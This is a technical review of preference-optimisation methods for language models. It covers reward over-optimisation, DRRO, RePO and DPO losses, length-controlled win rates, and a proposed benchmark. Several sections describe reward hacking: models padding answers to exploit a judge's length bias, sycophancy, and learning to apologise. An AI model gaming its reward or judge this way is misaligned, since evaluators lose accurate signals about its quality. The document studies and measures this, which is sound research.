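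An error limit that holds for every response is much stronger. *PoEM* (2026) notes that if two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, switching between them changes the value of any policy by at most ε. Optimising the learned reward then loses at most 2ε of true value, whichever policy results from training. Checking a sample of responses can't establish such a limit.

Adding more labels helps slowly if the labelled data has poor coverage. Under a bound in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), a coverage term ten times larger requires 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

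Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the choice of which responses to label can matter a lot. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 probability is split among 100 different bad answers, and each label corrects the judge only for the answer that received it. Even with 71,000 labels on the initial model's responses, there is at least a 95% chance that the trained model will give bad answers more than 70% of the time. Their alternative, envelope sampling, draws responses from a distribution designed to cover every policy that training might plausibly reach. About 1,540 labels on these responses are enough to correct all the bad answers with 95% probability. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify. Still, it reduced reward hacking in their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, while labelling the initial model's responses did not.

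A developer using DRRO could set the budget by comparing the proxy with trusted labels on responses from a model already trained against the proxy. The dynamic budget is cruder because KL measures how far the model has moved, but not whether the reward model is wrong about the responses it now produces.

Wang and colleagues use coverage to compare DRRO with DRO. DRO's bound depends on how much more often the best policy gives a response than that response appears in the reward model's training data, while DRRO's depends on differences between the policies that could plausibly be best. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data and every plausible best policy gives it 10% of the time. The response adds a factor of 100 to DRO's bound and nothing to DRRO's, because the policies don't differ on it. If another plausible best policy gave it 90% of the time, the 80-point difference would make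 DRRO's factor 800. DRRO has the better guarantee only when the plausible policies mostly agree about poorly covered responses.

A reward model's ranking accuracy is a poor substitute for these quantities. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. In earlier experiments in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models. A low gold reward can therefore result from slow training rather than over-optimisation.

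### What the closed form leaves out

DRRO's theory lets the policy assign a separate probability to every response to every prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that reduces regret on one can increase it on another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the closed form as a direction for training.

As δ grows, the ideal DRRO policy approaches equal probability for every possible response. This is a reasonable hedge in the two-response example, but a language model's possible responses are all strings of tokens up to the length limit, and almost all of them are gibberish. The sampled version avoids this problem by giving bonuses only to text that the current model writes, though the theory does not establish how good that restricted hedge is. A strong KL penalty instead keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which is a more sensible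 default.

### Other cautious objectives

DRRO's lead over DRO does not show that worst-case value is a bad criterion in general. The version of DRO in the experiment treats the proxy's score for every response as equally uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward that depends on how uncertain each score is:

cautious reward = −β log E[ exp( −r/β ) ]

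The average is over plausible values of the reward, such as the scores from several reward models. If two models both score a response at 1, its cautious reward is 1. If they score it at 2 and 0, the average is still 1, but the cautious reward at β = 1 is 0.57. At its two extremes, this rule gives the ensemble's average score and its lowest score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also maximises worst-case value, but over all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. Either approach would be a stronger baseline for testing DRRO than DRO is.

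The best theoretical argument for using regret rather than value concerns uncertainty about the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. For example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, and a mouse that goes to the corner in those mazes misses a reward of 1. Always going to the corner lowers the average reward by only 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average may produce this policy. Its worst-case regret is 1, so training to within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret would rule it out. Maximising worst-case value can fail here, because if even the best policy earns almost nothing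 in one maze, that maze sets the worst case for every policy.

In the grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than standard training on random mazes, though it didn't always find the right policy. The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour. DRRO addresses the opposite situation, in which the reward is least reliable on unusual responses, so these results don't directly apply to it.

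A low worst-case regret is also weak evidence that the reward model is right. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a small regret bound over one set of options does not mean the underlying preferences have been learned accurately, and that the bound generally does not transfer to another set. For example, if all the available answers to a prompt are about equally good, any choice has low regret, even if the reward model has learned nothing. A developer who changes the prompts or starts from a different model therefore has to estimate the budget again.

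## Checking for length exploitation

A slight preference for long answers in the labels can make a trained model much wordier. Suppose the reward that determines the judge's preferences includes a bonus of c per token, so that the judge prefers a response 10 tokens longer than an equally good one with probability σ(10c). The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, so each token multiplies that weight by exp(c/β). With β = 0.1, length shifts the policy's log odds between two responses ten times as much as it shifts the judge's.

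A rough calculation shows what this does to average length. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and judges compare pairs of these responses. The preferred responses are then about cs² tokens longer than the rejected ones on average. The factor of exp(c/β) per token lengthens the trained model's responses by cs²/β, so

increase in average length ≈ length gap between preferred and rejected responses / β

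A gap of 4 tokens would add about 8 tokens at β = 0.5, 40 at β = 0.1 and 80 at β = 0.05. Some of that increase may be worth having, since longer answers are sometimes preferred because they contain more useful information.

### Excess length in DPO

Park and colleagues measured the effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on a dialogue dataset and on the Reddit summaries from the over-optimisation experiments, then sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The last column of the table applies the rough formula to their data.

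| Dataset | Average length, preferred | Average length, rejected | Gap | Predicted increase at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 3.9 | 39 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.7 | 27 |

The DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the judges had seen. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. The formula predicts increases of 50% and 74% at β = 0.1, so a gap of 3 or 4 tokens in the labels is enough to produce roughly the observed effect.

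Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward. Following the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

L = −log σ( DPO margin + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The plus sign is correct, although it looks odd for a penalty. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer. The extra term raises the margin by 1, so at the start of training the pair pushes the model with a strength of σ(−1) = 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

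With the penalty, average length stayed much closer to that of the model before preference training. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising β also shortened answers, but gave worse results. Penalised models with a low β matched the length of unpenalised models with β = 0.5, and their win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The penalised models had also moved further from the reference policy, so length is not just a side effect of drift.

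The size of the penalty suggests that bias in the labels is only part of the cause. In the rough calculation, the penalty cancels the bias when α = c, or about 0.0007 for the dialogue data and 0.015 for the summaries. Park and colleagues report using larger values, 0.01 and 0.05, and answers still became slightly longer. (Elsewhere they give values of 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries, so a developer should tune α rather than copy it.) The calculation assumes that training finds the ideal policy, but a real model also has to generalise from its data to answers that no judge has compared.

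Length also helps explain why DPO can appear to stop improving early. On dialogue with β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length during the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL kept rising. With a length penalty of α = 0.1, the win rate rose steadily for two passes. The final model beat the unpenalised one, though its answers were almost half as long and its KL was less than 40% as high. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learns to exploit GPT-4's bias towards long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

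### Weaker models and tighter KL budgets

Rafailov and colleagues examined how reliance on length varies with model size and drift. For each checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line relating an answer's log ratio, log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], to its length. They calculated R², the share of the variation in log ratios that length explains.

Length explained much more of the variation for the model with 1 billion parameters than for those with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when the KL budget was tight, whatever the model's size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. Length is easier to learn than accuracy or relevance.

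This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a smaller β, which allows more drift, produces longer answers, because R² measures the share of variance that length explains, not the size of its effect. Suppose the log ratios have a standard deviation of 5 under a tight budget and length explains 40% of their variance. The part due to length then has a standard deviation of 3.2. Under a loose budget, the log ratios might have a standard deviation of 20, with length explaining 20% of their variance, so the part due to length would have a standard deviation of 8.9. Length matters less relative to other features in the second case, but its total effect is almost three times as large.

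Park and colleagues ran a similar regression and found that length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward on the trained models' own answers, but little or none on the dataset's responses. A developer who checks the implicit reward only on the training data could therefore miss length exploitation.

Part of this correlation would arise even in a model with no preference for length. On a model's own answers, the average log ratio of each token equals the KL divergence at that point, which is never negative. If it averages 0.05 per token, the expected log ratio is 5 for a 100-token answer and 10 for a 200-token answer. This effect tends to grow with drift, so it could contribute to the high R² of the smallest model, which drifted furthest. It would not explain why R² was higher under tight KL budgets. Answer length is more direct evidence and is easier to measure.

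In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the length penalty did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Under tight KL budgets, the penalised model had a lower raw win rate than the unpenalised one but a higher length-corrected win rate.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval 2 asks a judge model to compare a system's answers with a baseline model's answers to the same 805 prompts. The raw win rate is the judge's average preference for the system. Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled version in 2024 to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers to each prompt were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

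P(judge prefers the system's answer) = σ( system term + length term + prompt term )

The system term is a constant that reflects the quality of the system relative to the baseline. The prompt term allows for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for it. The length term is

φ × tanh( length difference / standard deviation of the length differences )

where φ is a fitted coefficient. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so beyond a certain point a longer answer gains almost nothing more. After fitting the model, the evaluator sets the length term to zero for every prompt and averages the resulting probabilities.

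Suppose the system term is −0.4, φ is 0.5, the prompt term is zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, so the predicted preference is σ(−0.02), or 49.5%. The correction removes the length term, which lowers the predicted preference by 9.4 percentage points to σ(−0.4), or 40.1%.

The regression adjusts for padding and useful detail alike, so if longer answers win because they explain more, it removes credit they deserve. It also works poorly if nearly all of a system's answers are much longer than the baseline's. The tanh value is then close to 1 on nearly every prompt, so the data can't show how much of the system's success comes from length rather than quality.

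### RePO's chat results

Kim and colleagues report both win rates for their chat experiment. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Four Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each wrote one response to every prompt, and GPT-5-mini scored each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The response with the highest average score became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

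It is unclear whether these labels favour longer responses. The helpfulness instructions tell the judge not to reward verbosity, but they also reserve the top two scores for "extensive" or "in-depth" answers. The choice of models could also favour length, if those that usually score highest also produce longer responses. Kim and colleagues do not report response lengths for the training data or the trained models.

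Comparing the raw and length-controlled win rates provides an indirect check. If the raw rate is higher, length helped the system against the baseline. The table shows the raw rate minus the controlled rate in percentage points, along with win rates on Arena-Hard, for which Kim and colleagues report no length correction.

| Model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Gap | Arena-Hard |
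|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | DPO | 25.84 | 23.90 | 1.94 | 23.4 |
| 1.7B | KTO | 38.93 | 34.73 | 4.20 | 30.4 |
| 1.7B | RePO | 43.66 | 36.61 | 7.05 | 27.1 |
| 1.7B | RePO_det | 41.42 | 34.95 | 6.47 | 26.6 |
| 4B | DPO | 33.92 | 32.89 | 1.03 | 44.5 |
| 4B | KTO | 55.78 | 52.31 | 3.47 | 63.9 |
| 4B | RePO | 60.12 | 55.08 | 5.04 | 60.1 |
| 4B | RePO_det | 55.53 | 51.66 | 3.87 | 59.9 |

RePO has the widest gap at both sizes. The gap also depends on the win rate, because the logistic function is steepest near 50%, so a given length advantage adds fewer points to a low score. But RePO's gap is still the widest in log odds. At 1.7B it is 0.29, compared with 0.18 for KTO and 0.10 for DPO. At 4B the figures are 0.21, 0.14 and 0.05.

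The 1.7B model had a gap of −2.2 points before preference training, which suggests that its answers were shorter than the baseline's. After training with RePO, the gap was +7.1. RePO most likely made the answers considerably longer, although the gap also depends on how strongly the judge responded to length.

After the length correction, RePO still leads DPO by 12.7 points at 1.7B and 22.2 at 4B, so length does not explain that lead. Length matters much more in the comparison with KTO, where the correction cuts RePO's lead from 4.7 points to 1.9 at 1.7B and from 4.3 to 2.8 at 4B. With 805 prompts, a win rate can have a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the remaining lead over KTO could be noise. KTO also beats RePO on Arena-Hard at both sizes. These results suggest that RePO is about as good as KTO on chat and that its apparent lead on AlpacaEval comes partly from length.

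RePO's wider gap may come from its look-ahead term, because the usual effect of β does not explain it. RePO used β = 1 here, against 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for KTO, and a larger β normally limits growth in length.

### Token weights in RePO_det

In RePO_det's printed loss, as in RePO's, later tokens count repeatedly because they enter several look-ahead averages. In a five-token response, the average at token 1 covers tokens 2 to 5 and gives each of them a weight of 1/4. The average at token 2 gives tokens 3 to 5 a weight of 1/3 each. Continuing to the end gives these total weights on log π_θ:

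| Token | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/4 + 1/3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 | 2.08 |

The weights sum to 4 before rounding. In a response of T tokens they sum to T − 1, because every token except the last contributes one average and the weights in each average sum to one. The look-ahead term, summed over the whole response, therefore grows with length.

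This affects how much the model learns from each pair. At the start of training, the model equals the reference policy, so every log ratio is zero and only the look-ahead terms remain. If each token has a log-probability of −0.5 and β is 1, a five-token response scores −2 and a ten-token response scores −4.5. If the longer response is preferred, the margin is −2.5 and the pair's gradient weight is σ(2.5) = 0.92, compared with 0.08 if the shorter one is preferred. DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5.

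The imbalance is extreme for responses of realistic length. If two responses differ by 100 tokens, the margin is −50 when the longer one won and +50 when the shorter one did, so the loss initially gives the pair almost full strength in the first case and practically none in the second. In effect, the look-ahead term is Park and colleagues' length penalty with the sign reversed. Their term adds α for each extra token in the preferred response, whereas this one subtracts about 0.5.

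The last token also has the largest weight. If the software counts the end-of-response marker as a token, a pair whose preferred response is longer strongly lowers the probability of stopping where the shorter response stopped. Pairs whose preferred response is shorter would have the opposite effect, but they barely affect the model at first.

The imbalance may not disappear as training proceeds. If we simplify by giving every token a look-ahead weight of 1, the policy that best fits labels based on reward is proportional to

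√π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / 2β )

DPO's ideal policy contains π_ref, where RePO_det's contains the square root of π_ref. Suppose the reference policy prefers a short answer to an equally good long one by odds of 9 to 1. DPO's ideal policy keeps those odds, while RePO_det's reduces them to 3 to 1. Long responses usually have lower probabilities because their probabilities are products of more terms, so RePO_det tends to favour them more than DPO does.

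This argument is an inference from the printed formula, and the chat results do not fully support it. RePO's gap is wider than RePO_det's at both model sizes, by 0.6 points at 1.7B and 1.2 at 4B. The argument implies that RePO should show less length exploitation, because its look-ahead term compares the model with the behaviour policy, so log μ offsets much of log π_θ. That term can still grow with length when the behaviour policy gives its own text higher probabilities than the model in training does, which may explain some of the wider gap.

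Kim and colleagues' training code may also differ from the formula, for example by dividing the score by the response length. They built on OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. Their project page and poster give the same estimators as the paper, but neither links to an implementation of RePO. A search for RePO code may lead to the wrong method, because *RePO* (2025) uses the name for ReLU-based Preference Optimization, which is not based on regret.

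Anyone implementing RePO_det can check for the imbalance by recording the loss before the first update. DPO's loss always starts at 0.69. If preferred and rejected responses differ by 50 tokens and each is equally likely to be longer, the loss for RePO_det as printed would start at about 12.5 in this example. Splitting the pairs by whether the longer response won would show whether one group contributes nearly all the gradient.

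### Comparison with length normalisation

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, scores a response by its average log-probability per token. It doesn't use a reference policy. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) derives a simple loss of this type:

L = −log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x) / |y_l| )

SimPO multiplies the average log-probabilities per token by β and requires a minimum margin between them. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 100-token response and a 200-token response both average −0.5. Their scores are equal at the start of training, so the pair has the same influence whichever response the judge preferred.

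The same idea could repair RePO_det. Dividing each response's total look-ahead term by T − 1 would turn it into a weighted average and remove the initial imbalance in this example. It would keep the heavier weights on later tokens, which may be what helps in mathematics. But it would make the look-ahead term much weaker relative to the log ratios, so a developer would need to tune its strength. Kim and colleagues do not test this change or include SimPO among their baselines, so it is unknown how RePO compares with a length-normalised loss.

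Normalisation removes the effect of adding up more tokens, but a judge who prefers long answers still produces labels that favour them. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues also find in *REFA* that normalisation creates a new shortcut, because models can satisfy the loss by cutting poor responses short instead of learning what was wrong with their content. Their method therefore controls the probability of the end-of-response token. A developer who uses normalisation should check for answers that stop too soon as well as for padding.

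## Designing a benchmark that would test the claims

None of the language-model experiments described above compares regret-based and reward-based losses over a range of label counts with equal tuning. The protocol below would do this with models small enough for a university laboratory. Two simulated judges, one that follows reward and one that follows regret, label the same responses, and every method is trained on each set of labels separately. If RePO needs fewer labels than reward-based methods because it correctly assumes that labels reflect regret, its advantage should be larger on the regret labels. If the advantage is the same on both sets, the loss may still be useful, but for a reason other than that assumption.

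### One gold reward and two judges

The protocol uses the gold-reward set-up that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Human judges can't supply the labels for this test because nobody knows what rule they follow, and they are too slow and expensive to score every checkpoint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives slowness and expense as the reason nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used synthetic rewards. People might disagree with the gold model's scores, but those scores define "true quality" exactly within the experiment.

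The laboratory collects 100,000 pairs of complete responses to short writing tasks and scores each response with the gold model, G. For a task x, the reward judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ( k[ G(x, A) − G(x, B) ] ), where a larger k makes the labels less noisy.

The regret judge has to use RePO's definition, since the definition of Knox and colleagues predicts the same labels as reward for complete responses. RePO's score for a response is

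G(x, y) − Σ [ V_opt(s_t) − V_μ(s_t) ]

Here the sum covers four points that divide the response into five parts. At each point, the laboratory estimates the two values by sampling 16 continuations from the behaviour policy and 16 from the reference policy. V_μ is the average gold score of the behaviour policy's continuations, minus β times their average log ratio to the reference policy. V_opt is β log E[ exp(G/β) ] over the reference policy's continuations. Suppose the reference policy wrote the response, β is 1, and four continuations from one point score 0, 1, 1 and 2. Then V_μ is 1 and V_opt is 1.24, so this point lowers the response's score by 0.24. RePO's loss works token by token, so the laboratory should repeat part of the labelling with more points to see whether the result changes.

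The regret labels depend on β because RePO's values include the KL penalty. The protocol sets β to 1 for labelling, as Kim and colleagues did for training. This slightly favours RePO, which is acceptable because the test is meant to give regret-based learning its best chance of success.

Both judges should also be equally noisy. The laboratory picks k separately for each judge so that both choose the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. At that accuracy, a label carries about 0.28 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits at 90%. Without this adjustment, a method could need fewer labels because one judge made fewer mistakes.

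### Behaviour policies and planted biases

The reference policy writes some of the responses, and a weaker and a stronger model from the same family write the rest. Recording the behaviour policy helped PPL most when several policies had produced the data, so a test with only one could miss the benefit. The three models share a tokeniser, so RePO can use the recorded probabilities directly. The laboratory also collects 30,000 pairs written entirely by the reference policy, because χPO's guarantee requires such data.

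All three models should sample at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Kim and colleagues generated their chat data at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this setting changes them to 0.64 and 0.36. A log-probability computed before this adjustment would therefore not describe the policy that generated the text.

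To plant a length bias, the laboratory adds c(|A| − |B|) inside the judge's logistic function, with c set to 0, 0.002, 0.005 or 0.01. When two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer, the judge picks the longer one 50%, 55%, 62% or 73% of the time, respectively.

The gold model may already favour longer responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that reward models can pick up users' preference for long answers. The laboratory should therefore estimate how the gold score changes with length among responses to the same prompt, and subtract that trend from the score. This may remove credit for useful detail, but it leaves the planted bias as the only reason for a judge to favour longer responses.

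Another set of labels should have a different bias, such as favouring apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give apologetic responses high scores. A model trained with a length-normalised loss could keep its answers short and still learn to apologise.

The laboratory should measure length and apologies directly, because an average gold score can hide them. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot training, found that task success could rise while a specific failure became more common.

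### Methods and tuning

| Method | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| DPO | Standard direct loss based on reward |
| SimPO | Length-normalised loss |
| KTO | Matched or beat RePO on mathematics without using regret |
| χPO | Resisted over-optimisation at a small β in earlier tests |
| RePO | Regret loss with recorded behaviour policies |
| RePO_det | Regret loss for data without those records |
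| GRPO with a reward model | Tests whether a separate reward model makes better use of the labels |

The reward model should start from the same model as the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF can produce much worse results when the two come from different lineages. GRPO should have a KL penalty, since omitting it would make the baseline unusually weak.

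Every method gets 24 tuning trials on 10,000 labels, which avoids the unequal tuning in RePO's mathematics experiments. The laboratory searches the same range of learning rates for all the direct losses. It chooses a separate range of β for each method, because a given value has different effects in different losses. Each range is chosen to produce KLs from about 1 to 100.

Unlike the DRRO experiment, this benchmark should not use the gold model for tuning, because that would fit the settings to the test. Instead, the simulated judge that labelled the training data compares each trial's answers with the reference policy's on 500 separate prompts. This uses 12,000 labels per method, which a developer should include in the total label count. Checking how well each model ranks held-out pairs would take fewer labels, but Rafailov and colleagues found that ranking accuracy had little relation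 to the quality of a model's answers.

### The grid of runs

The main grid crosses the seven methods with five label counts (1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000), five values of β, three random seeds and the two judges, which makes 1,050 runs. Testing every length bias at every label count would quadruple that number. The laboratory can instead test the three non-zero length biases with 30,000 reward labels, which adds 315 runs. Testing the apology bias at the same label count adds another 105.

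Each direct loss trains for 1,600 updates of 64 pairs, however many labels it has. That is about 100 passes through 1,000 pairs or one pass through 100,000. If each run made only one pass, more labels would also mean more updates, which confounded RePO's truncation experiment. The laboratory saves checkpoints after 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 updates because over-optimisation can begin early. GRPO's updates use newly sampled responses and are not comparable, so its runs stop when KL reaches 100.

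The direct-loss training runs in the main grid would take roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations, assuming a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 tokens per pair. That is several hundred hours on one modern data-centre GPU, excluding evaluation and the GRPO runs.

The grid has to produce over-optimisation before it can show that a method prevents it, so DPO's gold score at the smallest β should rise and then fall. If it doesn't, the laboratory needs a smaller β or longer training. The reward-model baseline should also over-optimise less with more training data, which would match what Gao and colleagues found.

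### Measuring labels, decline and length

To measure the saving in labels, the laboratory takes DPO's gold score with 30,000 labels as the target and finds how many labels each other method needs to reach it. Suppose DPO scores 0.90, and RePO scores 0.80 with 10,000 labels and 1.00 with 30,000. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of label counts gives about 17,300 labels for RePO to reach 0.90, a saving of 42%. The simulated judge chooses the checkpoint and β for each method, since a developer would have to choose them without a gold model.

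To measure over-optimisation, the laboratory plots gold score against KL and records the peak and how far the score has fallen when KL reaches four times its value at the peak. On the example curve from the section on direct preference losses, the score would fall from 1.8 to 1.1.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the peak. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measured win rates had independent standard errors of 1.8 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.3 points better than it was. The laboratory should therefore use half the test prompts to find the peak checkpoint and the other half to measure its win rate.

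The laboratory should compare response lengths at equal KL, for example at 5, 10, 20 and 40. Otherwise, a method that had barely changed the model could appear to resist length exploitation. A long answer has more tokens over which to diverge, so the laboratory should also report KL per token. When c is 0, neither the labels nor the gold score favours length, so any growth in length must come from the loss or the training process. Measuring that growth would directly test for the imbalance in RePO_det's printed formula.

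A second gold model from another family should score the final checkpoints, because rankings can change with the judge. People could also compare a few of the checkpoints in pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* converts win rates from pairwise comparisons into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, which puts all the checkpoints on one scale.

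### Ablations for RePO

If RePO does well, the ablations test whether this is because it estimates regret or because it puts more weight on later tokens.

| Change to RePO | Expected result if regret matters | Expected result if token weights matter |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the look-ahead term | Larger drop on regret labels | Similar drop on both kinds of label |
| Replace μ with the reference policy in the look-ahead term | Drop on mixed data | Little change |
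| Shuffle μ's contribution between pairs | Drop on mixed data | Little change |
| Average over eight sampled continuations | Improvement | Little change |

Removing the look-ahead term from RePO gives DPO with the same β and learning rate, which is the missing run. Replacing μ with the reference policy gives a form of DPO that weights later tokens more heavily.

For the shuffling test, the laboratory only needs to exchange one number per pair, because μ contributes a constant to the margin. It should exchange these constants between pairs with similar response lengths, because the constant partly offsets the look-ahead term's tendency to grow with length. Unrestricted shuffling would also remove this offset, so RePO might get worse because of length even if knowing the behaviour policy had no other benefit.

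### Results that would decide each claim

The laboratory should publish its decision rules before training begins. The table uses 25% as the smallest reduction in labels that would justify adopting a new loss. This threshold is a judgement, and a developer with very expensive labels might choose a lower one.

| Claim | Support | Weaker support | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO saves labels because it models regret | Saves at least 25% on regret labels compared with the best non-regret method, and clearly less on reward labels | Saves labels equally on both sets, or beats DPO but not KTO | The whole 95% interval for the saving on regret labels is below 25% |
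| Behaviour-policy records help | RePO beats RePO_det and the shuffled version on mixed data | RePO beats only one of them | Any advantage over both is too small to matter |
| RePO reduces over-optimisation | Peak at least as high as DPO's, with a smaller decline | Smaller decline but a lower peak | Decline as large as DPO's or larger |
| RePO reduces length exploitation | Answers grow less than DPO's at equal KL, with no loss of gold score | Answers grow less but gold score falls | Answers grow as much as DPO's or more |

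Finding no difference refutes a claim only if the estimate is precise. If the interval for the reduction in labels needed runs from −10% to 40%, the experiment is inconclusive. An interval from −5% to 10% would rule out a worthwhile reduction in this setting.

The reward labels also help a developer decide whether to use RePO. If RePO saves labels only when the judge follows regret, the developer would need evidence that real annotators do so. If it saves labels with either judge, the developer wouldn't need that evidence.

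### How many prompts and training runs are enough

If a model wins on about half of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, its win rate has a standard error of √(0.25/805), or 1.76 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. This calculation treats each judgement as a win or a loss. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, which usually vary less, so the actual margin can be smaller.

Comparing two models takes more data, because both win rates contain errors. If each model answers a separate set of n prompts, the required number is

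n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the typical win rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, each model needs about 9,800 prompts. With 805 prompts each, the smallest difference the laboratory could reliably detect is about 7 points.

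Giving both models the same prompts reduces these numbers. An easy prompt then helps both models, and only prompts that one wins and the other loses affect the difference. If q is the share of such prompts, the required number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

| Share of prompts with different outcomes | Prompts needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 30% | 5,900 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
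| 10% | 2,000 |

If two evenly matched models' results are unrelated, their outcomes differ on 50% of prompts and pairing doesn't help. Suppose instead that, out of 1,000 prompts, both models win 400, both lose 400, the first alone wins 110 and the second alone wins 90. The first model's win rate is then 2 points higher, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

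A judge can also compare the two models' answers directly. If their win rates against a common baseline are 51% and 49%, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first should beat the second 52% of the time. Detecting that difference from an even split takes about 4,900 prompts, with one judgement each.

The protocol uses 4,000 test prompts, enough to detect a 2-point difference in win rate if outcomes differ on a fifth of them. The gold score is more sensitive than a win rate because it also measures how much better an answer is. If the difference between two methods' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1, 4,000 prompts are enough to detect an average difference of 0.044.

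More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would then take about nine runs per method, even with unlimited prompts, so the three seeds in the main grid are too few. For the comparisons that decide the claims, the laboratory should do ten training runs per method at the chosen settings and resample both runs and prompts when it calculates confidence intervals.

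### What existing benchmarks can show

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a language model to judge chat responses. They can show whether a trained model writes answers that the judge rates highly, but a single final score doesn't show how many labels training needed or whether the model's quality had started to decline during training.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard still leave room for small models to improve, but less for strong ones. In RePO's chat experiment, the best 4-billion-parameter models already won at least 60% of comparisons on both. An improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 55% would raise a 95% win rate only to 95.9%. With 805 prompts, the first gain is 2.8 standard errors and the second is about 1.1. A laboratory testing a strong model would need a stronger baseline, so its results would not be comparable with older ones.

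The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of method. Kim and colleagues report results from two judges on MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10. At 4B parameters, KTO scored 8.22 and RePO_det 8.18 with GPT-4.1, but 6.93 and 6.97 with GPT-5.1. At 1.7B, KTO scored 6.92 and RePO 6.88 with GPT-4.1, but 5.32 and 5.43 with GPT-5.1. Changing the judge reversed both rankings, although MT-Bench has only 80 questions and such small gaps between methods could easily be noise. Every score was also more than a point lower with GPT-5.1, a much larger difference than the gaps between methods, so scores from different judges can't go in the same ranking.

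Another weakness of AlpacaEval 2 is that GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and judges the comparison, so it may favour answers in its own style. In RePO's chat experiment, a GPT model also labelled the training pairs. If the labelling model shares biases with the judges, training could raise the scores by teaching the trained model to produce answers those biases favour.

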